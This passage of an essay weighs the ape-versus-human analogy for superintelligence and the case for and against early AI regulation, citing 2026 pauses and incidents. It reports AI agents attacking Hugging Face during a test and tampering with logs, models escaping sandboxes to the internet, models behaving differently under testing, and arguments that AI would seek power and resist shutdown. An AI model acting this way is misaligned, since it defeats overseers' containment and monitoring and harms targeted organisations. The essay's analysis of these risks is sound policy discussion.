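The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that a machine could be to us as we are to apes. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. On his view, apes can't create explanations at all, so they differ from people in kind rather than degree. A machine could think faster and remember more, but people can already use computers and paper to make up the difference.

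Vinding quotes two writers who reach a similar conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson replied to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He says goldfish don't understand people mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstract, whereas humans have whole sciences of the mind. Ramez Naam considers the extreme case of a computer that uses all the energy of a star. He points out that physics already limits how much it could compute, and that game theory and evolutionary theory give us some idea of how programs inside it would compete.

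These are good reasons to think that a superintelligence wouldn't be a complete mystery to us. Apes have no comparable theory of human limits. But we can know a thing's general limits without knowing what it will do next. Knowing that a burglar can't travel faster than light does little to help a householder predict a break-in.

Deutsch's claim is about what people could eventually understand, but an overseer may have only an afternoon. Thousands of agents could produce plans and software faster than people could check them, even if each page were understandable.

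Chess also shows how little understanding may help. Vinding cites an estimate that a perfect player would have a rating of about 3,600 on the Elo scale, compared with 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If *D* is the difference between two ratings, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

A difference of 718 points gives an expected score of 0.016 per game, or about 1.6 points from 100 games. A draw counts for half a point, so Carlsen could expect roughly three draws and 97 losses. He would lose even though he knows the rules perfectly and could probably follow an explanation of most of the winning moves afterwards.

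Chess has fixed rules and equal sides, whereas in the world people can start with most of the resources, refuse to play, or use one machine against another. But chess does show that people can lose to a machine without failing to understand it the way apes fail to understand us. Even if Deutsch is right about understanding, people may be no safer.

### Would machines keep getting smarter?

The comparison also assumes that a machine could get as far ahead of humans as humans are of apes. Bostrom expects AI to take many years to get from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee, then pass the whole human range in "a few moments" and keep improving.

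Vinding doubts that the human range is so narrow. Chess computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997, and by then they had about a million times more computing power. A beginner rated 300 is also much further below Magnus Carlsen than Carlsen is below perfect play. But chess is a poor guide to the speed of progress elsewhere, as Astra's jump over its predecessor on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles showed.

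A more general objection is that improvement gets harder. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that those who expect machines to improve themselves explosively haven't shown that the returns wouldn't diminish. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and he cites an estimate that doubling the density of computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding adds that recent trends in economic growth and computer hardware are a reason to doubt that an explosion is coming.

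Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, agrees that the crucial question is what he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra ability a system gets by using its ability to improve itself. A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Let *I* be the ability of the systems that do AI research, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*r*,

where *c* is a positive constant and *r* measures the returns.

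- If *r* = 1, ability doubles at regular intervals.
- If *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so progress continues but slows down.
- If *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, an endless series of doublings is over in about 3.4 years. No physical system can do that, so the formula has to break down at some point, but a great deal could happen first.

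Thorstad in effect thinks that *r* is below 1, but nobody has measured *r* well. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help shows that AI is contributing to its own progress, but not whether that contribution will grow or shrink as the easy improvements run out.

Even if Thorstad is right, diminishing returns don't mean that progress stops at the human level. Carlsmith lists constraints on the brain that don't apply to a computer: it has to fit inside a skull, it runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. A modern chip switches billions of times a second, though it doesn't think millions of times faster, since a model needs an enormous number of operations to produce one word. Chess programs improved slowly but kept improving after they had passed every human.

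If Thorstad's argument succeeds, it is a strong reason to doubt a sudden explosion in machine intelligence, but a much weaker reason to doubt that machines will eventually far surpass people. Slow progress would still be good news, because it would give people time to test each generation of machines and correct mistakes.

### Apes didn't build us

Carlsmith thinks the main weakness of the comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. They had no way to do so and no warning. Developers, by contrast, decide what data a model learns from, how they reward it, what it can connect to and whether to run it at all.

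In his talk, Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees haven't "flicked the off switch to humanity", in reply to people who would simply switch off a dangerous machine. Humans, he said, anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would do this better than humans do. He has a point about a machine that is already far ahead of people and spread across many computers. But people, unlike chimpanzees, will have a switch to begin with, so what matters is whether they notice a problem while it still works. Bostrom's stronger reply is that people come to depend on technology, and that nobody could now shut down the internet without doing enormous damage.

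People can also choose how to build a machine and still not get the result they intended. Carlsmith finds the comparison with evolution "somewhat sobering". Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but it produced people who want sex, sweet food and interesting work, and who use contraception. A training process that rewards one thing can likewise produce a system that pursues another.

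Researchers can at least try to design against this. As Campanella explains, Russell wants machines that pursue only human objectives but remain uncertain what those are, so that they defer to people when in doubt. Bostrom, too, is fairly optimistic that researchers can solve the problem, and wants a machine that uses its intelligence to learn what people value. The two men who made the gorilla problem famous both think it has a solution, so it would be odd to treat it as proof of doom. But they also think someone has to find the solution before building the machine.

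### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker object that the comparison confuses intelligence with ambition. Humans compete for status and territory because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Nobody has to build those drives into a machine. Pinker thinks people who expect a superintelligence to seize power are projecting the psychology of aggressive men onto it.

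The usual reply is that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal. Carlsmith's central hypothesis is that a capable system that makes plans will often have a reason to gain power, whatever its objective, because power helps to achieve most objectives. Being switched off is an obstacle to nearly all of them. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the radioactive material is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

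Bostrom's examples are deliberately absurd. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make people smile might take over the world and put electrodes in their faces. One given a hard mathematical problem to solve might turn the planet into a computer and treat people as a threat to the project.

Gorillas show how one species can harm another without hostility. People have cleared gorillas' forests for farmland, timber and minerals, usually without thinking about the gorillas. People have also protected them, and after decades of conservation there are now more than 1,000 mountain gorillas, so losing control to a smarter species doesn't necessarily mean extinction. But it was humans who decided to protect them, which was Russell's point.

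Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence alone isn't enough. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* says the gorilla problem arises when a system meets three conditions: it is at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, it has a goal that almost everyone would object to, and it won't let people change the goal or shut it down. The ape comparison bears only on the first condition, so evidence for the other two has to come from AI systems themselves. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to Carlsmith's hypothesis, but the agents were only trying to get a passing grade.

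### How much can one case prove?

Humans and apes are only one case, and other cases show that a difference in intelligence isn't always enough to give one side control, or always necessary. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, as Carlsmith points out, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Humans haven't got rid of rats or mosquitoes, despite trying hard. Some groups of people have also conquered others who were just as intelligent, because they had better weapons or carried diseases the others had no resistance to.

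In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool and object to thinking of it as a separate species. That view is reasonable for a chatbot that responds only when prompted, but it fits less well with agents that work for hours without supervision.

The ape comparison fails as a forecast. A single example can't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and the first step of the argument credits brains with too much of what culture did. The weakest part is the claim that people couldn't understand a smarter machine, because humans, unlike apes, have general theories of minds and machines.

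A narrower claim about control is easier to defend. Systems that are much better than people at planning, persuasion and research could become too powerful for people to overrule, even if people understood perfectly well what was happening. Whether they would use that power against anyone depends on their goals, how developers train them and how much access people give them. Carlsmith accepts this much, but in 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at only about 5%, then raised it to over 10% the following year. He based his estimate on six separate premises and calls it "highly-unstable".

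Even a 5% chance of permanently losing control would be a reason for precautions, and the narrower claim suggests what they should address. In November, OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence exceeds people, which assumes that the size of the gap is what matters and that someone can measure it. But the toddlers tied with chimpanzees on one set of tasks and scored twice as high on another, so a single number may not capture the gap.

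## Why make the rules early?

Someone can accept that superintelligence calls for precautions and still want lawmakers to wait until the danger is clearer. People who want early regulation are asking lawmakers to make rules before the harm has occurred or anyone has proven that it will.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue for making rules early because "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They point out that governments took decades to confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI.

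Bengio and colleagues' claim about costs is more convincing for some measures than for others. If AI turns out to be harmless, a government loses little by having hired experts and protected whistleblowers, but it might lose a lot by having stopped companies from training models. They want governments to take the first two steps now and halt training only if needed. They don't calculate either loss.

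Seven of the same researchers helped write a successor, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. It argues that if AI starts to compress years of AI progress into months, governments will have to rely on whatever they prepared beforehand. It is more tentative than the 2024 paper, calling the evidence "mixed" and mostly listing measures for governments to "consider". It also warns that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

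### Law is slow

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021 but could not enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, until 2 August 2026. AI can change a lot in that time. METR (2026) measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person needs for the same tasks. It estimates that this length doubled every 196.5 days between 2019 and 2025.

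- From the proposal to the start of enforcement took 1,929 days.
- 1,929 / 196.5 ≈ 9.8 doublings.
- 2^9.8 ≈ 900.

At that rate, AI would go from four-second tasks to one-hour tasks while a single law went from proposal to enforcement.

Progress has been faster recently, with a doubling time of 88.6 days since 2024. If that continued for another 1,929 days, there would be almost 22 doublings, and task length would grow from one hour to 3.6 million hours, or about 1,800 years of full-time work. It is hard to say what such a task would be, so extending the trend that far is not justified.

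Progress could also accelerate further. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the returns to AI research between 1.2 and 1.9, and progress accelerates when returns are above 1. If AI did all the research, returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about 18 months. But a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent this, and Chan and colleagues say the data are too limited to tell whether it would.

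The main weakness of the calculation is that task length doesn't measure danger, so a 900-fold increase in task length doesn't mean a 900-fold increase in danger. Writing a large accounting program takes much longer than stealing an administrator's password, but the theft could do far more harm. The harm also depends on what the system can access and how good the defences are.

Task length is also an imprecise measure of ability. According to a METR (2026) note by one of its main developers, the task length AI can handle is 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that relies on vision than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed only about two minutes' worth of human work at making coffee in the real world. METR (2026) adds that the choice of test tasks alone can often double or halve a result.

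Legislatures sometimes move faster. In March 2020, the US Congress passed an economic relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring Covid a national emergency. Legislators can also update a bill while they negotiate it, as EU legislators did when they added rules on general-purpose models that the 2021 proposal lacked. But Congress acted quickly in 2020 because the emergency had already begun, and people who want early rules hope to avoid having to legislate during an emergency.

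### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with regulating any new technology. When a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city could have kept cars out in 1900, for example, but few people then could have predicted traffic jams or suburbs that are impossible to live in without a car.

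Bengio and colleagues expect companies, governments and armed forces to face pressure to hand decisions to AI systems and reduce human checks, because rivals that do so will work faster and more cheaply. A rule requiring human checks would be easier to introduce before organisations dismiss the people who could do them.

But the dilemma is also a reason to wait, since early regulators know the least. Amodei argued in June that a law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the most serious dangers. Anthropic supported transparency laws instead, hoping the information they produced would help legislators write better rules later.

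The *Science* paper suggests that people could foresee more than this implies. It named breaking into computer systems as an ability that auditors should look for, warned that AI systems might form coalitions with one another, and criticised existing rules for leaving out systems still in development. All three points are relevant to the attack on Hugging Face two years later. The paper didn't predict the details, but it asked for outside auditors to have access "from the start of model development", which would have covered the stage when the attack happened. It is unclear whether auditors would have noticed anything in time.

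There are two main proposals for escaping the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues want laws with strict requirements that take effect automatically once AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. Chan and colleagues want governments to learn more first. They say current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report, so they suggest requiring standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces.

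Automatic triggers would inevitably hold back some harmless models, a drawback that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't reliably show that it lacks one, so legislators would have to set the triggers cautiously.

Collingridge himself advised favoring decisions that people can correct later. That is a good reason to give an early law an expiry date, but the advice helps only with mistakes that leave someone able to correct them.

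### Harms that nobody can undo

Cars became safer largely through trial and error. A manufacturer sells a car with bad brakes, people die, investigators find the fault, and the company recalls the car. This process is terrible for the victims, but everyone else benefits from what the investigators learn.

The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, an essay by the ethicist Jonathan Moreno, argues that this approach could fail with a machine of superhuman intelligence, because once it exists "a recall may be beside the point". He suggested that developers assess the implications before each critical step, much as medical researchers need a review before starting a clinical trial. Moreno also found it odd that the law had many rules on biological experiments that might accidentally create a "smart" laboratory animal, but none on engineering that might create a superhuman machine.

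Less capable systems could also do permanent damage. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can't get every copy back. AI might help some people design viruses and others design vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while health workers have to give the vaccine to one person at a time. Chan and colleagues also worry that AI could make one government or company so powerful that courts, voters and rivals could no longer restrain it.

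However, trial and error may still work if small failures come first. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give people time to respond. Amodei describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and thinks even an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

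The lessons might not carry over to stronger systems, though. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced models may behave differently when someone is testing them, so developers could fix every failure they saw and still miss the most important one. The irreversibility argument is therefore most persuasive before a large jump in ability, when the old lessons are least reliable. It gives little reason to delay a slightly better version of a well-understood model.

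### Can companies hold back on their own?

A simple table shows why even careful companies may not slow down alone, as their employees warned in July. In it, companies A and B can each slow down or race. The first number is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
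| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A law can change the result by penalizing racing. If the penalty is worth *F* points, a company that races gets 4 − *F* when the other slows down and 2 − *F* when the other also races. Any *F* above 1 makes slowing down the better choice in both cases, and both companies gain from such a law.

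But the table may exaggerate how much a company wants to race. If its leaders fear a disaster that would also hurt them, racing while the other company slows down might be worth only 2.5 to them. Each company would then slow down if it were sure that the other would too, so reliable inspections might be enough, without any penalty. In November, OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which is the problem we would expect in this second version.

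The events of 2026 partly fit the first version. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is unusually direct evidence for the competition argument, because Anthropic itself made pausing depend on its rivals.

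Yet companies did pause, contrary to the claim in the first version that they never would. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company stopped again in September after a model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the internet. OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost".

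Anthropic then delayed training its next AI model by at least six weeks. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Its smaller research projects continued. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls even six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker quotes a Google employee as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google continued to release models.

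Outsiders also can't easily check a voluntary pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Its author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share listing, and the legal risk of making a false statement there makes the claim more believable.

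The delay's cost to Anthropic is unclear. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors like caution.

If caution attracts investors, customers or staff, competition can make companies safer. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in the practices. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him saying that only a law can make compliance widespread.

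The pauses show that companies can hold back for weeks, but not that they would do so for a year while a rival caught up. That is a good reason to make rules binding, but less clearly a reason to make them *early*, since a law passed later could also end a race. A binding law also doesn't help much if it can't be enforced against the rival.

### Delay has victims too

The precautionary principle combines several of these concerns. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) describes it as the view that the authorities should require steps to reduce a threat when something may be dangerous and the size and development of the danger are uncertain. Supporters need only show that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe and that nobody knows how likely that is.

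The uncertainty is large. Mandel cites a comparison in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a forecaster with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. A legislature could wait a very long time for the two groups to agree.

The main objection is that people also suffer when a useful technology arrives late. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so if a 90-day wait in AI development delayed a cure by 90 days, about 150,000 more people would die.

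However, delaying AI development wouldn't always delay a cure by that much. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload that process unless governments reform it. If promising drugs are already queuing for trials, 90 more days of AI progress would only make the queue longer. In that case, a government could save more lives by improving trials than by letting AI companies move faster.

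The principle can also defeat its own purpose when applied strictly. Mandel warns that a very cautious civilisation might fail to develop a technology it needed to avoid extinction. AI might help to stop a pandemic, for example, so both building it and not building it could be dangerous. The principle doesn't determine which danger should count for more.

Supporters of a delay can argue that delaying a safe AI system is a smaller mistake than building an unsafe one. A delay loses the benefits the system would have brought in the meantime, including lives saved. If people build an unsafe system and permanently lose control of it, they could lose those benefits and everything that would have come after. This is a strong argument for a short delay with a specific purpose, but it gets weaker as the delay gets longer and more people die whom the system could have saved.

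Amodei asked what anyone would do with the extra time from the 2023 pause, and the same question applies to any delay. He now wants Congress to require a waiting period. According to Mynavi News, human researchers would spend it studying a much more capable model before anyone used that model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the period. An indefinite ban is harder to defend this way unless its supporters can describe the work that would eventually end it.

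### Were the incidents of 2026 the warning?

Early regulation was supposed to come before the harm, but in 2026 AI agents attacked real companies. A rule on keeping agents inside their test environments would now come after the kind of failure it is meant to prevent, which has happened at several companies, including Anthropic.

The incidents look much more like a warning than like the catastrophe the rules are meant to prevent. Amodei notes that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal financial damage, but he fears a more capable swarm. Chan and colleagues use the attack to illustrate how AI systems could escape containment, and add that the agents tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

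OpenAI tightened its security after July, which a sceptic could cite as evidence that companies learn from such incidents without a law. But another of its models escaped its sandbox in September. That incident was much smaller, and OpenAI stopped the training. Still, the company hadn't solved the problem in two months, despite strong motivation and enormous resources.

The incidents give regulators real failures to study, which makes it harder to argue that they would be guessing. They don't show that a permanent loss of control is likely, but a legislature that waits for proof of that may get it too late to act. Legislators also risk writing rules only for the last incident. A law requiring better isolation for cybersecurity tests would be a sensible response to what happened in July, but it would do little about an AI system that a company had deliberately put in charge of its research.

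## Why wait before making such rules?

People who want legislators to wait often point out that nobody knows what the next dangerous AI system will look like, so an early law may restrict the wrong thing. They also argue that early rules would concentrate power, shield large companies from competition, discourage invention and let China take the lead. Several of them accept that AI might be catastrophic. Their arguments are much stronger against a ban on creating AGI than against rules such as a duty to report accidents.

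### Overpopulation on Mars

In the mid-2010s Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about an evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when "we haven't even landed on the planet yet" (*Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*). Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was too far away for him to work on productively.

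The practical half of this argument has held up better than the forecast. Researchers published the network design behind today's chatbots in 2017, so a law written in 2015 might well have been about robots or game-playing programs. But AI agents have since attacked Hugging Face, in what NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports as an "unprecedented cyber incident". Although the agents were neither evil nor superintelligent, their attack gave researchers and legislators a real case to work on.

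Ng kept to his view after chatbots arrived, telling a US Senate forum that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped" (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng*). He compared AI to electricity, which has too many uses to list. Governments set safety standards for toasters and power stations without licensing research into electricity, so the comparison favours rules on how AI is used. The comparison works less well for AI agents, which can do things that neither their developer nor a customer asked for.

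Governments have misjudged digital technologies before. The US once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) describes how the courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and how encryption became the basis of online banking. The example supports caution about early rules, but it also shows that a government can reverse a bad one.

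The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the July attack as a normal accident rather than a sign of doom. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that is bound to happen eventually in a complicated system whose parts quickly affect one another. The term isn't very reassuring, though, because Perrow thought people should abandon a technology if its normal accidents would be catastrophic enough, and he put nuclear weapons in that group.

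Waiting for better evidence helps only if someone supplies it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that no law required OpenAI to disclose the attack in such detail. If the company had said less, legislators waiting for evidence would not have learned as much. Their limited knowledge is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements, but it is also a reason to make companies report what goes wrong.

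### AI as a normal technology

The fullest case against restricting AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, because they expect it to change society over decades and think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws.

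"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing a method, such as a language model, from making products with it and from the much slower process of getting people to use them well. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, when factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

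Safety concerns also slow adoption. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew. If hospitals and banks are slow to trust AI for reasons like this, legislators have time to see problems coming.

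But slow adoption by businesses doesn't prevent misuse, because a criminal can use AI to attack a factory without redesigning it first. Narayanan and Kapoor say this in their May 2026 essay, explaining that their argument about slow adoption was about jobs, not misuse. They also argued in their original essay that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this, because it happened during a test.

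Their other main argument is that capability is different from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they think people can prevent a capable system from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe. They would give each system access only to what it needs for its task, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a limit. People who fear superintelligence doubt that such limits would hold, so they concentrate on giving the machine good aims.

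OpenAI's agents did get past the limits on their access. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a security failure with well-known remedies, but OpenAI's tighter security didn't prevent the September escape.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expect AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues doesn't refute the second prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity willingly. But AI's lead over professional canvassers makes the prediction look less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

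### What would change their minds?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. It argues that the resulting models would make every claim about what AI can't do irrelevant.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, partly accepts this. He told a machine-learning conference in July that his framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The two sides therefore disagree much less about whether such a discontinuity would matter than about whether one is coming.

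In September, Narayanan gave his reasons for doubting it, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI leads. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, he wrote, yet they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving humans the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to describe. He added that the software precedent is "no guarantee". The speed-up METR found at Anthropic suggests a larger effect than he describes for software, but it is not yet an explosion.

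### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than restrict who can have powerful AI. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, built safer browsers and got better at distributing fixes, and no one restricted access to computers. For years, free programs have found software flaws at a scale no human could match, and they have mainly helped defenders. Governments can guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

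Narayanan and Kapoor think restriction is brittle by comparison. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. If a government relied on restriction alone, a cheaper way of training models could suddenly undo its defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). By their account, he thinks AI is different because it can develop abilities that even its developers didn't expect, and a hospital can't prepare for an attack that nobody has imagined. Resilience also takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to improve their defences, and they admit that the US government has done little about it.

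Restriction and resilience may work better together. The two authors accept that evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They emphasize recovery, but recovery would be impossible after a permanent loss of control. Their case against restriction depends heavily on their being right that such a loss is implausible.

### Who would end up with the power?

Rules that keep powerful AI from dangerous people also limit it to the companies allowed to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that many products would then depend on a few models, so one flaw could expose all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers could study the best models closely. A government that decided who could publish a model would also gain power over its critics.

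However, power is already concentrated without such rules, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and leaving those companies alone doesn't disperse it. How much a rule would concentrate power also depends on the rule. Licensing is open to favouritism, since an official decides which companies may proceed. A ban on superintelligence lets no company build it, but enforcing the ban may require a very powerful authority.

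A related worry is that large companies can afford to obey rules that would ruin small ones. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take 0.01% of revenue from a company with sales of $50 billion and 50% from one with sales of $10 million. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), seems to have had a similar effect. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that soon after it came into force in May 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market among those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. Websites later went back to using more suppliers.

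Leading AI companies have a mixed record on AI rules, although they should lobby for them if the rules mainly protect them. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had pressed EU officials to weaken the AI Act while its chief executive publicly called for regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. So did Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs start-ups. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some of the bill's opponents were self-interested companies, but others were scholars who thought the government had not justified its demands.

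The companies' record doesn't look like a plan to crush competitors, but companies can still shape a law they didn't ask for. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wants a regulator that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job". Legislators can also exempt small developers, as SB 1047 did.

### The lost apps

Researchers have measured how rules affect innovation much more often for privacy law than for AI. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

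The second figure is more worrying, because the apps that disappeared had few users. Nobody can reliably predict which new app will succeed, so a rule that stops half of new apps may also stop nearly half of future successes. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues used a model of the market to estimate that users would eventually lose 32% of their consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

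They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused most of the app disappearances. In December 2017 Google had announced that it would remove apps not updated for recent versions of Android, its first big clear-out in ten years. Then 116,654 apps vanished in a single day, more than a month before the privacy law took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed that spring, and Europe produced less than 18% of Google Play's revenue.

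The criticism is persuasive about the apps that disappeared but less so about the ones that never appeared. In the original paper's data, the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't have caused. Still, the law covered any company in the world that handled Europeans' data, so the researchers had no good group of unaffected apps for comparison. The decline began before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating it or because the market was already slowing. The paper had also not been peer-reviewed, and its estimate of consumer surplus leaves out some of the value of privacy.

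How far the result applies to AI depends on the rule. The privacy law affected huge numbers of small developers whose apps earned little, so a modest cost could make an app not worth launching. A rule on creating AGI would directly affect perhaps a dozen companies that spend enormous sums on each model. But it could prevent many products if it banned downloadable models or delayed models that small companies build on. The lesson about unpredictable success also applies to AI, since legislators can't know which lines of research they are closing off.

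### Cures and growth

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to consider AI free of risk, but in *Import AI 458* he also calls building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance science and technology (Clark, 2026). On this view, any delay in building AI means lost cures and economic growth.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of that cost. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor noted that US economic growth had so far been average, so a short delay up to then would probably have reduced growth only slightly. *AI anxiety*, from a newsletter that strongly favours economic growth, explains why the gains may come slowly. Fewer than one in five US businesses used AI at the time, and a process can move only as fast as its slowest step. A company that designs a factory in a day may still wait years for electricity and permits.

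Slow adoption therefore weakens both the argument that the economy will suffer sudden harms and the argument that a short delay would sacrifice too much, though it does not justify an indefinite ban.

### Could a pause make AI more dangerous?

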